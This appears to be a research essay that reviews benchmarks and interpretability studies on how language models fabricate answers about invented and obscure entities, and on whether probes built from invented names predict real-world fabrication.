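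The per-model figures support the narrower conclusion that the test separates weak models from stronger ones but is little help in choosing among the stronger ones. The six models that fabricate on at least 66% of the impossible requests also fabricate on 4% to 16% of the solvable ones. Ten models with rates between 27% and 58% on the impossible requests all fabricate on 2% or fewer of the solvable ones, with no visible trend among them. MiniMax-M3, which has the best score on the impossible requests, fabricates on 9% of the solvable ones.

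### "Is it real?" and "What is it?"

PhantomBench is more informative about how to word a probe. Its six core models have an average fabrication rate of 16.2% when asked whether a concept exists and 33.4% when asked what it means. The rates for questions about dates and places fall in between. All the figures below are percentages for the full collection.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
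|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation for these differences. "When was X first identified?" presupposes that X exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B fabricates less often on questions about dates than when asked directly whether the concept is real. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions with a wider range of plausible answers draw more fabrication. A model can piece together an explanation of a disease from its name, but a date has to be specific.

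The wording of a question can reverse how models rank. Llama 3.1 8B ranks fourth of the six models when asked whether an entity exists, but first when asked about dates and places. The reversal is larger for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At its low reasoning setting, it wrongly accepts 4.7% of invented entities when asked whether they exist, compared with 7.4% for Llama on the same entities. When asked where they are or took place, it invents an answer 80.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Llama. An evaluator who asked only whether the entities exist would choose GPT-OSS, which is the wrong model for almost any practical use.

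Most people who ask about a medicine or a court case don't first ask whether it exists, so a probe meant to predict fabrication in deployment should mainly use questions that presuppose the thing exists. It should also report results for each wording separately, because averaging all four would hide the differences in GPT-OSS's results.

Such a probe should include requests for work as well as questions. Dasu and colleagues found that models fabricated on 64% of impossible programming requests phrased as routine documentation work, but on 43% of those phrased as coming from a learner. Each request had only one phrasing, so the 21-point difference is uncertain (95% interval 8 to 34 points). *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) uses a five-step scale that an evaluator could adapt: a neutral question, a tentative belief, a firm assumption, a request for an article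 supporting the claim, and a demand for one with citations. The scale concerns false or disputed claims rather than invented names, but the last two steps resemble things that users ask chatbots to write.

Answer format can have a similar effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" choice to multiple-choice questions caused many abstentions, and that the presence of an extra choice mattered more than its content. A test that gives models an explicit option to abstain may therefore record caution that they wouldn't show in an ordinary chat.

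### Abstentions that contain false claims

PhantomBench's judge counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, asks for context, or answers a corrected version of the question. Such a reply can still contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from various models and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. They checked these claims against the web and found false or invented information in 11 of the replies, or 17.2% of the 64. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be between 10% and 28%.

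If the 17.2% error rate among abstentions applied equally to all models, it would raise low fabrication rates far more than high ones. A model that fabricates outright on 10% of invented concepts would make false claims in about 25% of its replies, because about one in six of the other 90%, its abstentions, would also contain an error. A model that fabricates on 80% would rise only to about 83%. The first model would still be better, but by much less than the outright fabrication rates imply.

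Dasu and colleagues use a stricter rule. They count a reply as a fabrication if it warns that a package may not exist but supplies code for it anyway. These hedged replies make up 4% of fabrications for the two oldest models and 29% for the three models that fabricate least, although human and automatic labels for this behaviour agreed only 67% of the time. The choice of rule therefore probably matters most for the models that fabricate least. A developer could lower a model's PhantomBench score by training it to add warnings, while users still received much of the same invented detail.

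## HalluHard: the same questions about invented and obscure items

PhantomBench's correlation of 0.777 does not show whether models abstain equally often on invented items and obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues tested this in a small side experiment in HalluHard, separate from the long conversations with citations that make up most of the benchmark. Models abstained more on the invented items and fabricated more on the obscure real ones.

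### The 350 questions

The experiment has 350 short questions on five subjects, but only those on art and research allow a comparison between invented and obscure items. For each of these subjects, Fan and colleagues wrote 50 questions about invented items and 50 about obscure real ones. The obscure artworks are by lesser-known artists and hang in local galleries, and the obscure papers have fewer than 50 citations. The other 150 questions, on geography, history and science, concern things that are "extremely obscure or fabricated", and are not sorted into the two kinds. One asks for the elevation of Mount Everbriar, which does not exist. Another asks who the archivist of Port-Lys was in 1564, and its accompanying note does not specify whether the detail is obscure or made up.

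For art and research, HalluHard uses the same question templates for invented and obscure items. The questions about papers cover the authors, their institution, the year, the journal and the DOI (the code that identifies a publication online). The questions about artworks cover the creator, the year, the medium, the museum department that houses the work, and its culture or period. All of these questions presuppose that the paper or artwork exists.

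The published art examples do not fit this description well. One asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and the other asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work by an invented artist. The two questions ask for different things, and neither is among the five art templates. Some of the templates also suit a museum catalogue better than a local gallery. For example, a painting in a commercial gallery belongs to no museum department, so declining to name one is about the best answer a model can give. The research examples do match their templates, so the research half is cleaner evidence.

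### How large is the gap?

Fan and colleagues call the gap between invented and obscure items "pronounced" in both subjects. They plot the rates in a chart but give no table, and in the text they state the direction of the gap but not its size. The Decoder's news report on the benchmark, *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, describes the same chart as showing that models fabricated "far more often" about obscure items.

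The size of the gap matters because the samples are small. When two groups have 50 questions each and rates near 50%, the difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Combining art and research reduces the margin to about 14 points. Chance could plausibly explain a gap of 15 points for one model in one subject, but not a gap of 40 points.

Testing more models does not help much with this, and adding more items would help more, because every model answers the same questions. If the 50 invented paper titles are easy to spot, they are probably easy for all the models, so all of them will show the same gap.

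### Reasoning has opposite effects in two families

Some models can reason in writing before they answer, and developers often let users switch this on or off. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason often makes them worse at abstaining. Fan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. They suggest that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge.

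The two studies may be consistent. *AbstentionBench* covers many kinds of unanswerable questions, including underspecified and ill-posed ones. A model could get worse at identifying badly posed questions while getting better at detecting when it lacks information, such as who wrote a paper.

PhantomBench has a further case, but it is hard to interpret. Jung and Gonen report that GPT-OSS 20B invented a location for 80.4% of made-up entities at its low reasoning setting and 67.5% at medium. However, only 51.5% of the replies at medium finished before hitting the length limit, and the 67.5% covers only those. The true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 83%, depending on what the unfinished replies would have contained. When the question was whether the entity exists, nearly all replies finished and the rate fell only slightly, from 4.7% to 3.9%.

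The GPT-5.2 result matters more for the probe. If reasoning mainly raises abstention on obscure real items, a test with invented names will miss much of the improvement. One likely reason is that a model that already abstains on most invented items has little room to improve on them. The Apertus models had the opposite mismatch, with large gains on invented names and none on short questions about real subjects. A change in the probe score can therefore be larger or smaller than the change users will see.

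### Do traces in the training data explain it?

Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to a "dangerous middle zone", in which traces of a real item make a question seem answerable, and the model then fills in the missing details with likely ones.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of such filling-in. They asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three gave believable titles in roughly the right field, but none was correct. The years they gave, 2002, 2005 and 2007, were also wrong; the correct year is 2001. The models evidently had enough information to produce the right kind of title, but someone citing the dissertation needs the actual one.

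The explanation combines two ideas that make different predictions. One is that traces make a model treat the item as real, after which it answers whatever the user asks. The other is that the model guesses because it has some chance of being right, as it would under the scoring rules that reward guessing. If the chance of success matters, models should guess more readily at a paper's year than at its DOI, which is practically impossible to guess. If treating the item as real is enough, they should make up DOIs just as freely. The research templates ask for both, so the data to check this exist, but Fan and colleagues don't break the results down by template. (Studies of models' internal activity offer another way to test whether recognising a name is what sets off the answer.)

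Researchers could also test the role of traces using only real items. Fan and colleagues point out that what counts as obscure depends on a model's training data and on its knowledge cutoff, the date when that data ends. A paper published after the cutoff has left no trace in the data. If traces lead models to guess, a model should abstain on papers from after its cutoff about as often as on invented ones, and guess more about equally little-cited papers from before it. The papers from before and after the cutoff would all be real, so badly invented names couldn't explain a difference between them.

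### Names that give themselves away

That objection is serious for the experiment as it stands. In the published examples, the invented paper is called "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", while its real counterpart has a much more specific 18-word title about how to select donors of COVID-19 convalescent plasma. In the art examples, the real work has a plain title, "Surface 6", and the model may know its artist from other works. The invented one, "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", sounds like a fantasy novel. A model might abstain on the invented items because they sound invented, in which case the gap would be weak evidence about traces.

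Two results from other benchmarks suggest different answers about how much a mismatch between the invented and real titles could matter. In PhantomBench, the features that make an invented name look natural correlate with fabrication at only about 0.2. Taken at face value, this means that a name one standard deviation more natural than another would draw only about a fifth of a standard deviation more fabrication, so a modest mismatch could not produce a large gap.

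HalluLens suggests a much bigger effect. The 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested accepted 24% of names made up by language models and 58% of names recombined from those of real species and medicines. The two sets also cover different subjects, so the names may not explain the whole 34-point gap. But both sets are entirely invented, and the difference between them could easily be as large as the one between Fan and colleagues' invented and obscure items.

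The PhantomBench correlation comes from names that all went through the same recombining process, which limits how much they can differ. The HalluLens comparison is therefore probably the better guide to what happens when people or language models make up names freely. Fan and colleagues cite HalluLens as a similar observation because it found that models can often identify things that don't exist. But it found this most clearly for names that language models had made up, so it supports the objection at least as well as the idea of traces.

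### Some answers about obscure items are right

Because obscure items, unlike invented ones, have correct answers, less abstention on them doesn't translate fully into more fabrication:

fabrication gap = abstention gap − share of obscure questions answered correctly

Suppose a model abstains on 80% of questions about invented items and 50% of questions about obscure ones, a gap of 30 points. It then fabricates on 20% of the invented items. If it answers 10% of the obscure questions correctly, it fabricates on 40% of them, and the fabrication gap is 20 points. If it answers 30% correctly, it fabricates on 20% of them, and there is no fabrication gap.

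Fan and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this mistake by plotting fabrication separately from abstention. Models also rarely give correct answers about rare subjects in most tests, but some of Fan and colleagues' templates have answers that are easier to guess. A paper about COVID-19 plasma donors can only have appeared in the last few years, so a guess at its year has a fair chance of being right. A model that knows an artist's other work can often guess the medium.

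Grading errors could bias the result in the opposite direction. Elsewhere in HalluHard, an automatic judge checks claims by searching the web. A person who reviewed 100 of its verdicts on legal claims agreed with 94% of its judgments about whether the source was real and correctly cited. The judge's most common error was failing to find enough evidence for a source. Such a judge would mark some true answers about obscure papers as fabrications, but could not make the same mistake about invented papers. If Fan and colleagues graded the short questions the same way, the measured fabrication gap is slightly larger than the true one.

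### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have published a direct replication using the same questions about invented and obscure items with equally plausible names. Jung and Gonen come closest, with a far larger sample than Fan and colleagues'. Their human raters found real entity names somewhat more plausible than invented ones (4.29 out of 5, against 3.71), though that difference could be due to chance. Publishing the models' abstention rates on rare concepts would do much to establish the size of the gap.

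The other evidence is mixed, so we can't assume that every model is more careful with invented names than with real ones. Brzezinka's small test with Polish athletes points the opposite way, and GPT-OSS 20B also seems to be an exception. Robertson and colleagues found that it declined 55.9% of their questions about real subjects, many of them not especially obscure. At its low reasoning setting, it declined only about 38% of PhantomBench's questions about what an invented entity is. This comparison is only a hint, because the two benchmarks word their questions differently and cover different subjects.

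### How a large gap can coexist with a high correlation

Suppose that Fan and colleagues are right about the gap. Their result may look like a contradiction of Jung and Gonen's claim that invented concepts are a good proxy for rare ones, but both can be true. A correlation compares each model with the average of the group:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a model's abstention rate on invented items, y is its abstention rate on obscure ones, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across models. Because the formula subtracts these averages, lowering every model's y by the same amount does not change r.

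The five models below are hypothetical, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Abstains, invented | Abstains, obscure | Correct, obscure | Fabricates, invented | Fabricates, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 85 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| D | 75 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| E | 60 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 65 |
| Average | 81 | 45 | 10 | 19 | 45 |

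The correlation between the two abstention rates is 0.78, about the same as in PhantomBench. Of the ten pairs of models, the invented-name test ranks seven correctly and two incorrectly, and the remaining pair ties on obscure items. Someone who used the test to choose a model would usually choose well. But its average fabrication rate of 19% would underestimate fabrication on obscure questions by a factor of more than two. If every model's abstention rate on obscure questions were 20 points lower, average fabrication on them would rise to 65%, and the correlation would still be 0.78.

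No single multiplier converts one rate into the other. Model A fabricates eight times as often on obscure items as on invented ones, while for model E the ratio is only about 1.6. The most careful-looking model is the one whose score misleads most. A straight line does better. In this example, the best fit is

fabrication on obscure items ≈ 31 + 0.75 × fabrication on invented items

so a model with a perfect score on invented names would still be expected to fabricate on nearly a third of the obscure questions.

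HalluLens contains a real example of this. Ranking models by how often they accept names that language models made up gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they fabricate on real questions. But the average acceptance rate for those names is 24%, far below the average fabrication rate of 44% on the real questions. For the recombined names, the average acceptance rate is 58%, which is too high. Averaging the two acceptance rates gives 41%, which is close to 44% only because the errors happen to cancel. The level of a probe score depends heavily on how the evaluator made up the names.

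The two studies may also cover different degrees of obscurity. A paper with 40 citations has its title in 40 reference lists and probably in several online indexes, so many of the papers Fan and colleagues used could exceed PhantomBench's limit of 15 matches for a rare concept. Measuring abstention at every frequency from zero to several hundred matches could show the frequency at which the gap appears.

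An evaluator who needs to estimate how often a model fabricates on real questions can test a few models on both invented and obscure items and fit a line like the one above. The obscure questions should resemble users' questions in subject and length, since Fan and colleagues saw models abstain much more on these short questions than in long answers. The line will hold only while new models behave like those used to fit it. It would have failed for the smaller Apertus model, which improved on invented names but not on short real questions.

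## Inside the model: how recognising a name switches off refusal

Researchers have found a signal inside several models that tracks whether a name is familiar, and altering it changes whether the model answers. Such a signal should exist if traces of a real person or paper lead a model to guess. A name can be familiar even when the model lacks the fact that the user wants.

### Features for known and unknown names

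As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to something recognisable, such as basketball or doubt. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's numbers from a few directions out of many thousands. To check that a feature affects the reply, they can steer the model by adding the feature to its internal activity while it runs:

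x_new = x + α × d

Here x is the model's activity at some point, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. If the reply changes, the feature has a causal effect on it, which a correlation alone could not show.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and to Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored each feature by how well it separates the two groups:

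separation score = share of unknown entities that activate the feature − share of known entities that activate it

For known-entity features, the subtraction is reversed. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity and picked those at the top, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The top-ranked feature for unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B also responds to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

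This supports the probe, because the feature that identifies unknown entities also responds to things that don't exist, even though the unknown group came from a database of real things. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, unknown-entity features were active more often and known-entity features less often, as expected. This is similar to comparing papers from before and after a model's cutoff date, which would test the "dangerous middle zone", but Ferrando and colleagues measured features here, not answers.

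They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four kinds of entity. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. Strengthening the known-entity feature lowered refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were smaller in the two larger models. The steering was also very strong, with the added values about twice as large as the activity they were added to.

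The unknown-entity feature affects recall as well as refusal. Some parts of the model fetch facts about a name by attending to it, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, the version not yet trained to behave as an assistant. Assistant training therefore seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal, and in some models that connection is missing. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured how spread out internal activity is in several small models, including the Polish Bielik family. The measure separated familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, but the Bielik models almost never refused. Only the largest, with 11 billion parameters, refused at all, and it did so twice. Given the same prompts,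 Gemma-4-12B consistently refused questions about most of the obscure and invented athletes, but about only 7 of the 42 well-known ones.

A model can have the familiarity signal and still score badly on the probe. This may partly explain why models with similar knowledge, like Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5 14B, differ so much in how often they decline to answer. The link between the signal and abstention is also easy to override, since Brzezinka found that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

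### Refusal as the default

In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how recognising a name affects refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They used attribution graphs, which map how the model's internal features influence one another and the reply on a single prompt. In their account, the model refuses by default, and a familiar name switches the refusal off.

The team asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no information about this name, as would be true of an invented one. Without the chat format, it continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". The chat format by itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, and the unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen them. The word "sport" pushes the model towards naming one, but the push to refuse is stronger, and Claude apologised and said it could find no record of such an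 athlete. When the team artificially activated features for known entities and known answers, Claude stopped refusing and named a seemingly random sport.

A famous name inhibits the same refusal features. Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate the known-entity and known-answer features, and these inhibit the "can't answer" group. Claude replied "Basketball", but when the team suppressed the known-answer features, it sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty.

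The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. The team asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher. Claude answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in roughly the right field that Karpathy did not write. Several of the features that had responded to Jordan were also active here, though more weakly, and they inhibited refusal. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, Claude had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a real researcher whose name it did not recognise.

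A model might guess because it has some chance of being right or because it treats the subject as real. In the Karpathy example, recognising the name seems to have been enough to start an answer, and the model then produced the most plausible title it could. Three chatbots gave wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, which fits the same pattern. But some of the features involved represent a known answer and not only a known entity, so the model may still take some account of what the question asks.

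This is also a single example of a misfire in one model. The team reported that its interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and that the features it found explain only part of the behaviour. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan, whereas a similar intervention made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer about a well-known player. The general account is plausible because two groups reached it using different methods on different models. How often the misfire causes fabrication is unknown.

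### What this predicts for the probe

If the account is right, a model fabricates an answer when the name in the question suppresses refusal and the model doesn't know the answer. As with the HalluLens scores, the fabrication rate is the share of questions answered times the share of those answers that are wrong. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Subject of the question | Refusal suppressed | Wrong when answering | Fabrication rate |
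|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Real person, name recognised but few facts learned | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Famous person | 99% | 3% | 3% |

The probe measures only the top row. A low score there shows that unfamiliar names rarely suppress refusal. It doesn't directly show what happens after a name has suppressed refusal, because the model should recognise none of the names in the test.

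Obscure real subjects are a mixture. Some names, like Batson's, are unfamiliar to the model and should behave like invented ones. Others are familiar enough to suppress refusal, although the model has learned few facts about them. If s is the share of obscure subjects that the model recognises, then with the figures above

fabrication on obscure subjects = s × 56% + (1 − s) × 5%

This gives a fabrication rate on obscure subjects of about 10% when the model recognises a tenth of them, 31% when it recognises half and 51% when it recognises nine-tenths. The probe score is 5% in every case. If a developer then trains the model to fabricate on only 1% of invented names, and nothing changes for names it recognises, fabrication on obscure subjects falls by only two points when the model recognises half of them (s = 0.5).

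Differences in s could explain why earlier results seem to disagree. Models probably recognise few of Jung and Gonen's very rare concepts but more of Fan and colleagues' obscure papers and artworks, and a larger s would produce the gap Fan and colleagues found. Neither team measured recognition inside the models, so this explanation is untested, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, known-entity features should be more active on the obscure items that models answer than on those they decline.

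The prediction also depends on the names in the probe. Invented names made of familiar parts, such as "Delta Air train crash", may weakly activate known-entity features, as Karpathy's name did. A probe built from such names would then also partly test the misfire.

### Invented shops in half-familiar places

HalluLens contains some behavioural evidence on partial familiarity. Its language-model-generated names include businesses set in real cities and events set in real countries. Bang and colleagues sorted these places into three groups by how often their names appear in Google's collection of digitised books. Models accepted the invented businesses and events most often when the place had a middling frequency, and less often when it was either rarely or frequently mentioned. (One sentence in the paper says that acceptance was lowest in the middle group, but the explanation that follows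 it and the appendix both describe a peak.)

Bang and colleagues suggest that models can detect when they lack information about little-known places, and have enough information about famous ones to detect an invented name. They suggest that models refuse less often for places of middling fame because the limits of their knowledge are harder to detect there.

Fabrication increases from little-known to moderately known places, as the refusal mechanism would predict. An invented shop doesn't appear in the training data, but its city does, and the city's familiarity may be enough to weaken refusal. The decrease for famous places is harder to explain. If familiarity only suppressed refusal, models should fabricate most about invented shops in the most famous cities, so something else must reduce fabrication there. Detailed knowledge of a well-documented country could do this for an invented major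 earthquake, since a real one would probably appear in the training data. This explanation is less convincing for an invented bar in a large city, where thousands of real bars hardly appear in the data.

The paper's text gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The result supports the idea that partial familiarity is risky, but it doesn't show that known-entity features are responsible, because nobody examined the models' internal activity on these questions.

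An evaluator could bring the probe closer to real use by attaching invented items to real subjects of varying fame, for example by asking about a nonexistent paper by a real researcher. The test would still need no answer key, but the researcher's name could suppress refusal as it does in real questions.

### One direction or several?

A model may lack an answer because the subject doesn't exist, because the subject was absent from its training data, or because it learned about the subject but not the fact in question. If one internal signal controlled refusal in all three cases, testing any one of them would help predict the model's behaviour in the others.

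The most recent study of this kind is from November 2026. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for directions behind three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For each reason they wrote pairs of prompts that share a template. A knowledge pair might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a nonexistent novel called *Starlight Reverie*. The abstention direction is the difference in average activity,

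r = average activity on prompts to decline − average activity on prompts to answer

which they then scaled to length one. They calculated each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason before answering. In the middle layers, adding a direction generally made the model abstain more and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect.

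The directions also affected one another. When Itai and colleagues weakened safety refusals by subtracting the direction for harmful requests, the model also stopped declining a question about who plays Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in the film *When We First Met*. It named an actress who doesn't exist.

The overlap that permits this is small. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.19 between the most effective directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests. With a push of 16 units along one direction, the part that falls along the other is

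16 × 0.19 ≈ 3 units

The weakest pushes Itai and colleagues tried in Qwen were 2 and 4 units, and they saw noticeable effects even from small pushes. A modest overlap may therefore explain why strong steering for one reason for abstaining affects abstention for another.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much closer agreement, with similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models from three families. Part of the difference probably comes from their prompts, because the knowledge and safety questions share topics and wording, and many of the topics are sensitive. One template is a question about how to find a target's phone number. If the target is fictional, a model might decline because it has no information or because the request looks like an invasion of privacy. The similarities are also taken from the layer where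 agreement was highest in each model. For ordinary factual questions, 0.19 may be the more realistic figure, though it comes from a single small model.

Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell refused prompts from answerable ones. Classifiers trained on safety refusals correctly classified 81% to 86% of the knowledge cases, but those trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases, where guessing would give 50%. A general tendency to refuse may therefore contribute to refusals of invented names.

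This would be a problem for the probe because safety training could then improve a model's score without making it better at judging what it knows. Apertus 1.5 may be an example. Its new 8-billion-parameter model became much more likely to refuse harmless requests and invented names, but hardly more likely to refuse short factual questions. These are only three results from one model, and nobody has checked whether the same direction causes all three.

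Neither study can show whether one direction covers all gaps in knowledge. Itai and colleagues represent missing knowledge only with fictional entities. Son and colleagues use fictional or otherwise unsupported subjects, and they kept only the sets of prompts on which all six models refused and answered as intended. This excluded any question that a model should have declined but answered, so their directions describe only successful refusals.

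The evidence favours a shared signal for unfamiliar names, whether real or invented. The unknown-entity feature in Gemma responds to both obscure real entities and altered names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* likewise found that its familiarity measure gives similar scores to obscure real entities and invented ones. It warns against using the measure to tell the two apart or to detect false statements about familiar subjects.

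Models do have some internal information about such errors, but it appears in a different feature. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that Gemma 2B, an older chat model, had answered instead of refusing, and searched for features that distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. The best one also responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it identifies the wrong one about 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model had answered all these questions, so whatever this feature represents was not enough to make it refuse. Ferrando and colleagues did not report steering with the feature, so it may only accompany errors, and changing it might not prevent them.

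The missing experiment would build an abstention direction from recognised subjects alone. Each pair of questions would ask about the same person, one about a fact the model reliably gets right and the other about a fact it gets wrong. Researchers could then steer the model with the direction built from invented names and see which answers become refusals. If mainly the wrong answers became refusals, the probe would be measuring something that also protects users who ask about familiar subjects. If right and wrong answers became refusals at the same rate, strengthening that direction would reduce fabrication about those subjects only by making the model answer less often.

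## SyntHal: whether the same kinds of question fail for real subjects

A model that declines to name the CEO of an invented company may still give a country for an invented landmark. Both names are unfamiliar, so the kind of question must matter as well as whether the model recognizes the name. If the model also failed on the same kinds of question about real subjects, an evaluator could use invented names to find out where it is unreliable.

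*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 kinds of factual question, with both invented and real subjects. When the subject is invented, models fabricate much more often on some kinds than on others. They tend to answer those same kinds more accurately when the subject is real.

### Fifteen kinds of question

The SyntHal benchmark has 200 invented subjects for each kind of question. The questions cover facts such as a company's CEO, a star's constellation, a landmark's country or a person's father. Software builds the names from fixed lists of parts, such as Dalete Systems for a company and Tedoso Hall for a landmark. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only five of the 3,000 prompts as possible matches for something real, all about superheroes.

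In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues told four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer with a single short phrase. Another model judged the replies. Any specific answer counted as a fabrication, even a hedged one such as "I am not sure, but his name might be John", so hedging couldn't improve a model's score the way it can on PhantomBench. The judge's labels matched human labels on all 200 replies that the researchers checked.

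### What relational linearity measures

A relation links a subject to an answer, as "is in the country" links a landmark to France. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations, one simple calculation reproduces much of what a model does between reading the subject and producing the answer. Lu and colleagues use a version of it:

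ô = W s + b

Here s is the list of numbers that represents the subject halfway through the model, and ô is the map's prediction of the list that represents the answer near the end. W is a grid of numbers that mixes the entries of s, and b is a fixed list added to the result. A map of this form is called affine. W and b stay the same for every subject, so the same map must take Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar.

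Lu and colleagues fitted W and b for each relation on three-quarters of a set of real facts and tested the map on the rest. Their measure of linearity is

Δcos = average over the test facts of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

where o is the model's representation of the correct answer and cos is cosine similarity. The first term is how closely the map's output points in the direction of the correct answer. The second is how closely the subject already did. If the similarity rises from 0.05 to 0.95 for some fact, that fact contributes 0.9. A high Δcos means that one rule works well for the whole relation. A landmark's country scores 0.94, a star's constellation 0.92 and a company's CEO 0.62.

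A high score doesn't guarantee that the map finds the right answer. If a model represents all countries similarly, adding b alone will move any landmark closer to all of them. A stricter test is whether the map leads to the same first token as the full model. Across 28 relations, success on this test correlates with Δcos at 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model. The map matched the full model 53% to 56% of the time, compared with about 20% for always giving the relation's most common first token.

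Lu and colleagues hypothesize that a general rule of this kind makes it easy for a model to produce an answer for any subject, including one it has never encountered, and that without such a rule the model is more likely to decline.

### Linearity and fabrication on invented subjects

The correlation between a relation's linearity and the fabrication rate on invented subjects ranges from 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.84 for Mistral 7B. Linearity therefore accounts for between a third and 70% of the variation in that rate between kinds of question.

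With only 15 relations, a few unusual ones could produce this correlation. Lu and colleagues removed each relation in turn, and the correlation never fell below 0.52. Their intervals are still wide, from 0.19 to 0.95 for Gemma 7B. Removing one relation that fits Gemma's pattern badly, a superhero's archnemesis, raises the correlation from 0.66 to 0.80.

The correlation also holds for two larger Mistral models, at 0.90 for one with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion. The form of the names doesn't seem to explain it. Lu and colleagues had another model rate how real, fictional or nonsensical each name looked, and controlling for any of these ratings left a correlation of 0.67 to 0.70 across the four main models. Controlling for the length of the names or questions gave similar figures.

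The number of possible answers is a more serious rival explanation. A model asked for a continent has few options, so it can easily guess, and a small set of answers may also be easier to fit with one map. Lu and colleagues measured this with the effective number of answers,

exp(H), where H = −Σ p ln p

and p is the share of real subjects that have a given answer. Seven equally common answers give an effective number of seven, and the number falls if one answer dominates. When they controlled for its logarithm, linearity still had a positive association with fabrication, but it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). Differences between models and the effective number of answers together explain 61% of the variation in fabrication, and adding linearity raises this only to 65%. An evaluator could get most of the benefit by counting possible answers, without examining the model's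 internal activity.

This seems to conflict with Jung and Gonen's suggestion that a wider range of plausible answers leads to more fabrication. But they compared different tasks, such as explaining a term and giving a date. A model has more ways to explain a disease than to name a continent, but both kinds of question may be easy to answer without knowledge of the subject.

### Landmarks and chief executives

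For real subjects, Lu and colleagues used facts collected by Hernandez and colleagues. When a model answered instead of declining, it was more likely to be right if the relation was more linear. This held for all four models across 28 relations. With a simpler measure of linearity, which fits only a fixed shift from subject to answer, the correlation with accuracy was 0.48 to 0.57.

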